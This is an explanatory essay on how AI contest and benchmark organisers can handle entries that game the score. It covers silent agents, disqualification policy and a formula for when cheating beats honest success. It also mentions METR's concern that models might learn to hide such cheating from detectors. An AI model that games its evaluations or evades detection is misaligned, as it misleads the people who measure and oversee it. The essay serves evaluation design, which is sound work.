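An organiser should choose one way to score cheating attempts before seeing any results, and publish the scores from the other methods along with the rate of cheating. A reader who sees only a score of "11.3 hours" can't tell whether the model fails long tasks or cheats on them.

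### Entries that follow the rules but defeat their purpose

The organisers can disqualify an entry that breaks a written rule. It is harder to decide what to do with an entry that obeys every rule but is still useless, such as a silent agent that wins an airline contest. The organisers can accept, penalise or disqualify it.

There is a good argument for accepting an entry that follows the rule but defeats the purpose of the contest. The team did what the organisers' own rule asked. If organisers may reject any entry that defeats the contest's purpose, they may also reject one that they merely find inelegant. Joseph Weintraub's whimsical program was evasive, but it won the Loebner Prize fairly, and its success taught people something about the test.

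But accepting the entry is unfair to teams that understood the purpose and worked towards it. They may have noticed the same weakness and decided not to use it. If the entry wins, they will probably use the next weakness they find. The sponsor also pays for something nobody wants.

How organisers should treat an entry that raises the score without performing the task depends largely on the rules they announced. The rules can prohibit such entries, give a few examples, name a panel and allow appeals. Disqualification is then reasonable because teams had fair warning. Without such a clause, it's usually better to pay the prize, explain publicly what happened, and fix the rule for the next round. The organisers can still publish a second ranking without the entry, so that nobody mistakes it for progress.

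The panel needs a test that doesn't depend on taste, such as whether the entry would still do well if the organisers repaired the weakness in the score. A silent agent would fail this test, while an unusual but effective method would pass. BetterBoost, which imitated CausalBench's scoring test but still produced something useful, would be a borderline case.

Penalties suit entries that are only partly affected. The natural penalty is to give no credit for the affected tasks, which is METR's usual treatment, but it may not deter anyone. Suppose a program could solve a hard task honestly 20% of the time, while cheating always works and the organisers detect it 60% of the time. Cheating then earns credit in 40% of attempts, twice as much as honest work. In general, if $p$ is the chance of honest success and $q$ the chance of detection, cheating pays whenever

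$$1 - q > p.$$

The temptation to cheat is therefore greatest on the hardest tasks, where $p$ is small. To remove it in this example, the organisers would have to detect more than 80% of cheating cases, or subtract more than a third of a task's credit each time they detect one.

Heavier penalties also give entrants a reason to hide what they do. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and said it could worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Contest organisers have a similar problem if they run the same detector every year and publish how it works, because teams will keep the methods it misses and detected cases will fall whether or not cheating does. Organisers can get an estimate of cheating that doesn't depend on the detector by reading a random sample of entries by hand each time.
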